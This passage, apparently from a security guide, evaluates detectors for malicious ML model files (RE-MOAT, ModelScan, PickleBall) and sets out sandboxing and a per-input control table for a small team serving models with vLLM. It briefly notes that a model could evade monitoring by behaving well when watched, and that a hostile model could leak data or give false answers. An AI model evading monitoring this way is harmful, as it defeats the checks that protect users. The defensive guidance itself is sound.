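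The researchers also compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 models, nearly all from the collection Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall.

| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 275) | Malicious models missed (of 59) | Malicious models missed under the older labels (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ModelScan** | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| **ModelTracer** | 1 | 17 | 38 |
| **PyTorch's restricted mode** | 117 | 0 | 0 |
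| **PickleBall** | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| **RE-MOAT** | 0 | 0 | 21 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on how the models were labeled. The researchers reclassified 21 models from malicious to harmless because they did no damage, and 18 of these did little more than print a message. Under the older labels, RE-MOAT missed 26% of the malicious models. The change is reasonable because printing a message hurts nobody, but a team would surely want to know that a model file runs hidden code, since its author could replace the message with an attack in the next version. PyTorch's restricted mode stopped all of these files, so the two tools complement each other.

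On a laptop, preparation took between about 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on average, and recording added up to about 3.2 seconds. These delays are short enough for testing a model before deployment, but constant monitoring of a live server would need a faster recording method.

A malicious model could evade RE-MOAT by detecting the monitoring and holding back its attack. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers know of no model that does it. The tool also runs only on Linux, so they excluded three models whose attacks work only on Windows from the comparison. Like ModelShield, RE-MOAT would miss an attack triggered only by one particular photograph. The researchers plan to release the code after peer-reviewed publication. Developers can already get a cruder record with `strace`, a standard Linux tool.

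### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox is the best protection against undiscovered flaws because it does not depend on recognising an attack. The team should keep passwords and network access out of the sandbox, give it few permissions, and limit its memory and running time so that a malicious model cannot stall the whole machine. Scanners and conversion tools should also run in a sandbox, because they open the untrusted file too.

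Even in a perfect sandbox, a model must receive data and return answers, so a hostile one can misdiagnose a plant or hide one farmer's data in its answer to another. The website therefore has to treat the model's output as untrusted, just like a visitor's text, and should start a fresh process for each customer if the data are sensitive. The sandbox can also have flaws, so it needs updates too.

### One small team's deployment

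Suppose three developers run the plant company's website on one rented server. Transformers loads the university's plant model, vLLM runs a chat assistant that another company trained, and a reverse proxy receives every request.

| Input | Who must make it safe | The team's control |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments in the developers' own code** | Team | Test the code and respect documented limits |
| **Numbers typed into a form** | Team | Check the range before calling any library |
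| **Farmers' photographs** | The image decoder's maintainers | Limit the size, and decode in a separate sandboxed process |
| **Model weights** | The safetensors maintainers for reading the file, the team for choosing it | Accept only safetensors, and record the hash after testing |
| **`config.json`** | The maintainers of Transformers and vLLM for refusing remote code, the team for choosing the model | Leave `trust_remote_code` off, and pin the commit hash |
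| **The assistant's chat template** | Team | Read it, and read it again if it changes |
| **Ordinary chat requests** | vLLM's maintainers | Set lower limits, and leave direct embeddings off because of flaws such as CVE-2025-62164 |
| **Prompt injection** | Team | Don't let the assistant run commands or read other customers' data |
| **Web addresses of pictures** | Team | Have the proxy reject them |
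| **Connections to other ports** | Team | Block them with a firewall |
| **vLLM's cache directory** | Team | Let only vLLM's own account write to it |
| **Customers' own models** | Team | Refuse them until each can have its own sandbox |

The team is responsible for most of the rows, but many of its controls are settings it chooses once. Even the inputs that the maintainers defend require some work, because a fix protects the website only after someone installs it.

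The table also helps the team decide how quickly to upgrade. Strangers can send photographs and chat messages at any hour, so a memory error in the image decoder or in vLLM's request handling calls for an upgrade the same day. A fix for a flaw in model loading can usually wait a little if the server loads only files the team has already tested and whose hashes match. The team should install it before opening the next new model, even for a quick trial on a developer's laptop.
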